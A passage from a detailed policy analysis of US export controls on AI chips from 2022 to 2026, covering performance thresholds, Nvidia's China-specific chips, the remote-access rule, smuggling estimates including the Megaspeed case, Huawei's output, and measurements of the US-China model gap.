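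Chips raise a similar problem, because the rules depend on what the seller knows about the buyer. A customer may resell a chip or smuggle it to someone else, and Nvidia says it can't track individual resales. The rules can also fail when everyone is honest. Suppose an American company sells chips to a Chinese developer that really wants to build a commercial chatbot. A year later, the developer releases the model's weights, and an army downloads them. The seller had no military use to report, and no American item crosses a border when the army gets the model. Probasco and colleagues argue for keeping the chip controls partly for this reason, since the PLA was asking for models that DeepSeek had trained on American hardware. Only a restriction on all sales of the chip to China could have prevented this, because a rule about military customers would have allowed the sale.

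Export controls apply to a model only if it is exported, and neither downloading published weights nor using a model remotely usually counts as an export. Requiring licences for foreign subscribers would close part of that gap, but it would still depend on knowing who they are. The group behind the 2025 campaign hid its purpose even when prompting the model.

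## 2022–2026: what the chip rules forbid

On 7 October 2022 BIS began to require a licence to export any AI chip above a certain performance to China, whether the buyer was military or civilian, and it refused applications by default. Before then it had tried to distinguish between the two kinds of buyer. Officials cited military-civil fusion and argued that they couldn't rely on what Chinese buyers told them about their plans.

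Chips looked like the easiest part of AI to control because nobody can copy one and training a frontier model takes thousands of them. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's best ones. Two Korean companies and one American company make almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. TSMC's factories depend on American equipment, so the foreign direct product rules cover its AI chips.

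### The machines that make chips

Withholding finished chips would achieve little if Chinese factories could make equivalents. The October 2022 rules therefore required a licence for equipment going to Chinese factories that made processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or better, or advanced memory. They also barred Americans from helping such factories without a licence, even when no American product was involved.

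The United States could not control all of this equipment alone. Lithography machines print the circuit patterns on a chip, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch government has never let it ship one to China. ASML and Nikon of Japan make the older immersion machines, which can also produce advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times. American firms are strong in etching, depositing and inspecting layers, but so is Japan's Tokyo Electron. For a few months after October 2022, American toolmakers had to turn away Chinese orders that their Japanese competitors could still take.

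The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an unpublished understanding in January 2023. Japan began to control 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands began to control the more advanced immersion lithography machines in September. The Dutch controls did not cover some older ASML machines. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) extended American authority to those machines if they contained any American parts and were going to an advanced Chinese factory. A year later the Dutch government took over licensing them.

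Washington again combined pressure and deference in December 2024. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) counts 140 additions to the Entity List that month. A companion rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), controlled the fast memory used in AI chips and claimed authority over more foreign-made tools. Japan and the Netherlands were exempt from the claim over tools because they had their own controls, but South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt.

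### Total processing performance

To decide which processors need a licence, BIS uses two measures that it set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is working on. A chip can usually handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives about the same score for both. The maker calculates the score for every length and reports the highest. Like the MTOPS score of the 1990s, TPP is a theoretical peak. It leaves out the gain from skipping zeros, which chipmakers often include in their advertised speeds.

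The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip in square millimetres

Without the limit on performance density, a designer could split a powerful processor into several small ones, each below the total processing performance (TPP) limit, for the customer to reconnect. The density limit makes this expensive because a chip can only stay below it by using more silicon for the same performance.

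Under the October 2023 rule, a chip designed for data centres is in the stricter category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. BIS normally refuses to license such chips for China. A weaker chip is in a second category if it meets either of these tests:

- its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6;
- its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2.

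Exporters could send chips in this second category to China after notifying BIS and giving it time to object. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 falls outside both categories only if it is larger than 500 square millimetres, since 1,600 ÷ 500 is 3.2.

### Five Nvidia chips

The 2022 rule had instead covered a chip only if it both scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The table applies both rules to five chips, using Nvidia's published specifications.

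| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link to other chips (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 4,992 ÷ 826 = 6.0 | 600 | 2,039 | Covered | Covered |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 | Escapes | Covered |
| H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 | Escapes | Escapes |
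| H200 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 | Covered | Covered |

*The H20 and H200 came out after the 2023 rule. The 2022 column shows how the earlier test would have treated them.*

The A100 only just met the 2022 test, which suggests that officials wrote the test with that chip in mind. Nvidia already knew their concern, because an is-informed letter had stopped it from selling the A100 and H100 to China in August 2022. By November it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was an H100 with the same change. Both chips did AI calculations as fast as the originals. A slower link hinders training, in which thousands of chips exchange results, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that less data has to move.

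In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed from the test, and the H800 needed a licence. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was the same size as the H100, but its calculating speed was about 85% lower. Its TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below one limit, and its density of 2.9 is below the other. But the H20 reads its memory faster than an H100 does. A language model produces its answer one fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read a large number of weights from memory. The H20 was therefore good for running models, although its low calculating speed made it poor for training them.

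Nvidia broke no law with these designs. Chipmakers will inevitably design their next products to fit a published threshold, and they can release a new chip sooner than BIS can issue a new rule. BIS could have set much lower limits from the start, but those limits would have covered chips with little value for frontier AI and hurt the firms it wanted to keep ahead.

### The country tiers of January 2025

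Chinese companies could also look for advanced chips in other countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week, would have dealt with this by extending the licence duty to the whole world. It also controlled some model weights. For chips it sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the Netherlands, could buy nearly without limit.
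- China, Russia and other arms-embargoed countries faced refusal.
- Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and Singapore, had a national limit of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) a year for one customer did not count towards the national limit. Companies that met security standards could apply to build beyond that limit. An American cloud company approved to do so had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

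Nvidia and several governments in the middle tier objected strongly. Their best argument was that a quota on American chips gives a country a reason to help a Chinese supplier get started. But this was a guess about the future, since in early 2025 Chinese firms could not make enough AI chips for their own market. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

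No replacement for the unenforced rule was ready. In the House debate of 12 January 2026, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Democrat Gabe Amo complained that there were still no clear or consistent safeguards against adversaries using American chips remotely. The rule stayed in the regulations for eighteen months without being enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies could not be sure which parts of it remained valid, since some parts had only written earlier BIS guidance into law.

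### The H20 and the H200

In April 2025 BIS used another is-informed letter to tell Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory or link speed. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August President Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. The condition was strange because ECRA bars the government from charging a fee for a licence application, and because the payment did nothing to reduce whatever military risk had justified the restriction in April.

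The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. BIS published a rule implementing the decision in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. Officials now review applications for China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

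The rule names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The MI325X scores about 20,900, so BIS seems to have again set the limit to fit a product, this time to let it through. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, and applications to export it still face a presumption of denial.

An exporter has to meet a long list of conditions to get the easier review. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and the exports must not delay any American customer's order. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer has to screen its own customers, and the exporter has to give BIS a list of the remote users it expects from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. A buyer that rents out the chips may not transfer model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. This last condition uses a chip licence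 to control model weights, and it depends on the buyer's honesty.

The volume limit is generous. For any given product, China may receive up to half as much computing power as American customers have received. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American users, it could apply to send China 500,000, or about 7.9 billion TPP, which is ten times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed Poland over three years.

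The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of denial for the same chip. This makes little sense as a limit on what Chinese companies can compute, but more sense as a way to collect money. H200s made in Taiwan have to enter the United States before they go to China, and a proclamation of 14 January put a 25% tariff on them when they enter.

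### Why renting was legal

A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could still rent access to them abroad. Suppose a Malaysian firm built a data centre near Kuala Lumpur in 2024 and filled it with H100s. The sale needed no licence because the firm was not Chinese and Malaysia was not a restricted destination. The firm then let a developer in Shanghai train a model on the chips over the internet. Because the chips stayed in Malaysia, BIS did not consider this remote use an export.

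That view dates from before there were AI chips to rent. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes the three advisory opinions behind it. In 2009 BIS found that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter of what its customers produce with that power. In 2011 it said such a company needs no deemed-export licence for its foreign technicians. In 2014 it decided that letting customers use a program online does not export the program if they can't download it. The last opinion let online software companies grow without treating every foreign customer's use as a possible export. All three opinions answered particular companies' questions, and BIS did not intend them as a general policy on cloud computing.

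The end-use rules were only a partial remedy because they covered the Malaysian sale if the seller knew it had a military-intelligence purpose, but not if the Shanghai developer was an ordinary commercial one.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the licence requirement to commercial customers. An exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they are for any data centre outside the United States that will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS reviews applications case by case. It calls the chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence".

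"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, according to the law firms Morrison Foerster and Wiley. An H100 or H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so up to 757 of them stay under the limit. For the B200, the maximum is 333 chips. The total includes all the computing power in one data centre, or in several "linked" data centres that operators have networked to share work and data as a single system.

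DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 hours for the full training of its late-2024 model V3. A company with 757 of those chips could repeat that in about five months without its supplier needing a licence under the new end-use control. Frontier models now take far more computing power to train, so the limit is a real obstacle to training one on rented chips, but less of an obstacle to running one. The memory of 757 H200s could hold about 38 copies of Kimi K3's weights at one byte per parameter. A developer could also rent fewer chips from each of several unconnected data centres, which works well for serving customers but does not help with a single large training run.

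BIS regulates the chip rather than remote access to it, to avoid contradicting its old opinions. The export to Malaysia needs a licence because of what the data centre will do with the chips. If the data centre takes on the Shanghai developer later, the owner or operator needs a licence then, because the EAR treat a change in how someone uses an item within a foreign country as a transfer. Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the rule narrows the earlier exemption for cloud services without overturning it entirely.

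Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal contestable. It also points out that buyers cannot avoid the controls by building the chips into a foreign-made server, because the usual allowance for small amounts of American content does not apply.

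Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media user or products for a shopper, don't need a licence because BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This exception is reasonable, but it may be the hardest part of the rule to check. The same chips can run a recommender and train a language model, and companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok, do both. Someone who rents out servers often can't see what a customer is computing.

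The rest of the rule deals with where chips go and who designs them. BIS added a licence requirement for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it thinks diversion to other countries is especially likely. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports the deliveries. BIS is also considering import restrictions and other penalties for countries that tolerate evasion. The Malaysian firm in the example would now need a licence to buy the chips, even if all its customers were Malaysian.

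A Chinese designer might also order an AI chip from a foreign factory under a false description. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required factories to presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip. They could overcome the presumption if, for example, a trusted packaging company confirmed that the chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors; an H100 has 80 billion. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption when the designer is from a country that needs a licence for AI chips.

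BIS formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule, including its entry for model weights. The new licence requirements for five countries are much narrower than the rule's worldwide system of tiers, and they include no national quotas. However, the administration's control on commercial customers who rent computing power is in some ways as demanding as the one it abandoned.

Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar, the committee's Republican chairman, welcomed the rule as an important step. The interim rule is already in force, but companies can comment on it until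 19 January 2027.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad. Installing a chip directly in a Virginia data centre involves none of these, so the rule does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting it there. Congress has been considering a bill that could stop this, the Remote Access Security Act. It would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate a foreign person's use, over a network, of an item under American jurisdiction, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Bill Huizenga, a Republican supporter, argued in the House debate that those who can't buy an item shouldn't be able to rent it.

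The bill would ban nothing until BIS decided which items and users to cover. BIS would have to keep Congress informed but would not need its approval. Latham & Watkins points out that the power would extend to software and other technology as well as chips. Such a broad power would settle doubts about whether BIS may regulate online access, but it could also bring much of the cloud industry into a licensing system that the 2014 opinion had kept it out of.

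An earlier version of the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the current version in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Two Republicans and two Democrats had introduced a companion bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025), in December 2025. It was still with the Senate Banking Committee in March 2026. FDD Action, a campaign group, was still arguing for the legislation that June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

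On 3 December the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the AI Overwatch Act as the most important of them. For at least 18 months, it would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. BIS already presumes that it will refuse those sales, but an administration can reverse that policy in a few months, as happened with the H20 and H200. The Act would prevent an administration from doing this while the ban lasts.

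## 2022–2026: what the chip controls achieved

American officials wanted the chip rules to keep Chinese AI behind by keeping it short of computing power. But a Chinese developer that couldn't legally buy an H100 could still buy a smuggled one, rent one in Malaysia, use a Huawei chip, or learn to manage with fewer chips. To judge the controls, one has to estimate how much each option offset the shortage and how far Chinese models still trail American ones.

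### Smuggled chips

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after October 2023, when BIS stopped legal sales of the H800. Allen, an analyst at CSIS, told a House committee in 2025 that smugglers were moving H100s in bulk by early 2024. Journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. When some smugglers heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines.

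Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of how much AI computing power was smuggled into China. Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, converts every chip into H100-equivalents based on its peak speed on 8-bit numbers. It estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and three times what China gained from legal purchases of the H20.

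Epoch reached this number in two ways. The first method starts with indictments and press reports, which allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left for China. Epoch reduced that total to allow for false allegations and failed deliveries, then scaled it up to include unnoticed smuggling. Its central guess is that outsiders notice a quarter of the trade. For example, if half of the alleged chips reached China, that would be 141,000 chips, and dividing by 0.25 gives 564,000. Epoch's median by this method is 530,000.

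The estimate depends most on the detection rate. At 10%, the same 141,000 chips would imply a total of 1.4 million, and at 80%, only 176,000. Epoch based its guess at the rate partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is a reasonable analogy but not direct evidence.

The other method starts with sellers inside China, where trading in these chips is legal. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. After adding an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, it got a median estimate of 700,000 chips.

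Earlier estimates are similar. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000 (CNAS, 2025). Their evidence includes 132 listings for controlled chips, found in a search of three Chinese online marketplaces. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. But ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure, and Epoch used the CNAS method to count sellers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

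Trade statistics provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price in the biggest smuggling indictment, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Differences in customs classification could explain part of the gap, but Malaysia is only one route. The estimate makes the low end of Epoch's range look more likely to be too low than too high.

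Prosecutors have proved far less. By November 2026 the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations of chip smuggling. Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents on Epoch's list. In the first, prosecutors say that people at Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. They state explicitly in the indictment that $510 million worth reached China. A plea deal in a smaller case, Hao Global, covers 1,776 H100s.

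### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore, founded in 2023. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, but that Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch lists the other 50,000 as possibly smuggled, though its model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

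The Justice Department's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026) gives the official account. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

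In November 2026 the case became a scandal at Nvidia. ChinaTechNews' *CEO linked to Megaspeed charged with conspiring to divert Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a Megaspeed executive suspected of spying for Beijing. Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. He resigned, and Nvidia's board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that he told a Senate hearing on 3 December that Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

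The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced new charges in the Supermicro case on 8 December. Prosecutors allege that Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, used his businesses to hide that he was ordering servers for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some of whom had ties to the Chinese military. They also allege that the smugglers kept non-working copies of servers to show inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. All three defendants are individuals, not companies, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

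If the new charges are right, Epoch's list may count some chips twice. Epoch treated Megaspeed and the front company in the Supermicro case as separate, but prosecutors now say some of the Supermicro servers were for Megaspeed. If all of Megaspeed's missing chips were part of that scheme, the alleged total would fall from 282,000 to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. The overlap is probably smaller, because earlier reporting suggested Megaspeed bought from other suppliers.

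*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule of 19 November the first policy response to the Megaspeed scandal. The scandal probably hastened the rule but can't be the only cause, since the House had passed a bill on remote access in January. The rule fits the case closely, since the countries it singles out include Singapore, where Megaspeed is based, and Malaysia, where it has data centres.

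House Democrats are also asking why the case took so long. They asked Commerce for records on whether Nvidia had contacted investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Nobody has established that officials did anything improper, but the official timeline alone shows a problem with enforcement. Commerce was already suspicious in 2024, and Nvidia kept selling to Megaspeed until June 2025.

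### Computing power rented abroad

There is much less evidence about rented chips. Renting was generally legal until November 2026, so it led to no indictments, and cloud companies rarely name their customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* therefore estimates a lower limit, the computing power that Chinese companies are known to rent, and an upper limit, the computing power that cloud companies have available to rent.

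Epoch's rough estimate, based on customs records, is that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there, leaving about 18% for all other countries combined. Most of that 18% presumably serves other customers, but if Chinese companies had rented even a third of it, they would have added 60% to what China had at home. They could also rent in the United States.

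For the American government, it is less harmful for China to rent chips than to smuggle them, because a cloud company can cut off a customer in a day if the rules change, while a smuggled chip can't be recovered. The November rule could work only because much of China's supply was still in other people's data centres.

### Chips made in China

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI compared its output with Nvidia's:

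| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 (forecast) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading 2026 chip, in trillions of 4-bit operations per second | 2,000 (Ascend 950) | 13,500 (B300) |

Huawei's computing output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and the top of Epoch's range is 6%. On 8-bit calculations the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In practice the gap is probably wider, because Nvidia's software makes better use of its chips.

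The controls on chipmaking equipment explain much of this. Without ASML's most advanced machines, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can fit only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC. Fast memory is currently an even tighter limit, because Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity.

Huawei has worked around the memory shortage in two ways. Epoch expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use slower memory. These chips are meant for the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's text, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory traffic. About 510,000 more chips depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or got through smugglers. Many of Huawei's 2025 chips also had foreign processors. Analysts who took apart its best chip that year found silicon from TSMC and memory from Korean firms.

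The stockpile should run out in 2026. Epoch thinks Huawei's output could then stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it had only Chinese memory. Even if smuggling added ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied for the company's chips, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Early in 2026, however, Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of new AI computing power, at least on paper, mainly because legal Nvidia sales had paused. China met 41% of its own demand for AI chips by 2025, up from less than 10% in 2020, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. But the country is still short of chips, and Huawei's AI data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the largest American one.

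The equipment controls made it much harder for China to catch up in chipmaking, which is probably the export controls' clearest success. China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before 2022 and would have kept trying without them. Epoch's forecasts could still be too pessimistic about China's progress if Chinese memory makers expand faster than expected.

### Measuring the gap between models

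Estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from nothing much to eight months or more. They differ mainly because people measure it differently.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used a statistical method from school exams, treating each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability θ and every task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

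*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, then scales the abilities so that 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times better. On a task that DeepSeek V4 had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have had about a 93% chance.

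To estimate the gap in months, CAISI plotted the best released models from each country by date and fitted a trend line to each set. The Chinese line was about eight months behind the American one. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

DeepSeek's own benchmark results imply a lag of only about two months. The estimates differ because they rely on different tests. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 96%. On CAISI's private test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private results are probably the better guide. CAISI belongs to the department that runs the chip controls, which might give it a reason to find a large gap, but it chose its tests before it knew the results.

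Other measures give these figures:

- On Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Epoch AI gives a range of four to 14 months.
- Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7% in March 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026).
- Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, had the gap at about 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released a new model in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

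Percentage scores can make the gap look small. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 are six points apart on GPQA, but DeepSeek got 10% of the questions wrong and GPT-5.5 got 4% wrong, so DeepSeek made about two and a half times as many errors. As the best models approach full marks, the difference in scores shrinks even if the weaker model hasn't caught up.

Measuring the gap in months also has problems. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by eight points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI puts the average lag at four months, but it also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate eight points would take seven months. Faster progress in 2026 could explain the difference. Because companies release models in jumps, the lag also depends on how it is defined. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught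 Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that the answer depends on whether one compares a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend.

The gap also varies by ability. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyber tasks and found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Overall, a lag of four to nine months for released models seems most likely, and it was probably nearer four months by autumn.

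### What better algorithms do to a control

Better model designs, training methods and data keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) studied models released from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months.

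A fixed threshold weakens as the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability falls. The November 2026 rule lets a foreign data centre supply Chinese companies with the equivalent of 757 H100s before its chip supplier needs a licence. If the computing power needed halves every eight months, in two years those 757 chips could do training work that would take about 6,000 today. A slower estimate of the decline gives about 2,500 chips, and a faster one about 21,000. BIS could keep lowering the limit, but the rule would soon restrict chips of little military interest.

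The supercomputer thresholds of the 1990s became useless mainly because ordinary machines improved. With AI, the computing power needed for a dangerous task is also falling quickly, so the range of usable thresholds is shrinking from both ends.

A control can still preserve a lead, because better algorithms also help the side with more chips. Suppose a Chinese developer has a seventh of an American rival's computing power, roughly the ratio between the two countries in Epoch's customs data. To match the rival's current model, it has to make up a sevenfold difference, or 2.8 doublings. Better algorithms provide one and a half doublings a year. If its computing power also doubles every year, it gains two and a half doublings a year and matches that model in about 13 months, by which time the rival has a better one.

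This calculation is rough because companies, rather than countries, train models, and nobody knows how each company divides its chips between training and serving customers. Still, it suggests that even a large shortage of chips would produce a lag of only about a year. The measured lag is shorter, perhaps because Chinese developers concentrate their chips on a few training runs, adopt published methods and learn from the outputs of American models.

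### Did denial fail?

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that the policy failed by its own standards because the gap between American and Chinese AI narrowed during the three years in which Washington tightened its chip restrictions. On OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among many models, Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. They suggest that the controls may have sped this up by forcing Chinese companies to build cheaper models and give them away.

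Their evidence is strong against the claim that the controls would stop China from building advanced AI. It is weaker evidence of the controls' overall effect, because it compares China before and after 2022. The proper comparison, which nobody can observe, is with how China would have done if it could have bought as many H100s and B200s as it could afford. The gap might have closed sooner, or Chinese models might now be ahead.

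The controls were also leaky for most of those three years. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to fall outside the 2022 rule. Chinese companies could legally buy the H20 until April 2025, and smugglers may have supplied a third of China's computing power. Much of the catching up therefore happened on American chips, so it is weak evidence of what tighter controls would have done.

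The OpenRouter figures measure popularity with developers who shop around for models. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and anyone with enough chips can run a Chinese open-weight model outside China. A Chinese model can therefore be popular abroad while its maker is short of chips at home. The claim that Chinese models cost a fraction of what American ones do also needs qualifying. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, but the difference ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

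Supporters of the controls say that a chip shortage mainly limits how much AI a country can run. A single good training run can produce a model that rivals the best, but serving hundreds of millions of people or running thousands of AI agents requires chips continuously. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argues that the controls have slowed the expansion of Chinese AI without stopping its development. Observatorio Global UDLAP, a Mexican university project, summarises his argument and gives the example of Moonshot, which stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026 because it lacked computing power.

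Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their ambitions, according to Feith (2026), who defended the controls before the Senate Banking Committee. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips delayed the training of its next model. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that domestic chips use different software systems, so developers spend extra time adapting their models to each one.

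These statements are good evidence of a shortage but weaker evidence of its cause. American AI companies also complain that they can't get enough chips. Since January 2026, Beijing has itself contributed to China's shortage by discouraging companies from buying the H200. Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China isn't racing to build the most capable AI at any cost. It could equally mean that Beijing will accept weaker AI for a few years to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off.

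Better data could help to settle the argument:

- **Training records.** If developers disclosed how many chips of which kind they used for each model, researchers could compare Chinese and American models trained with similar resources.
- **Differences within China.** Some companies have large data centres abroad and others rely on Huawei. If scarcity makes developers more inventive, the second group should be catching up faster.
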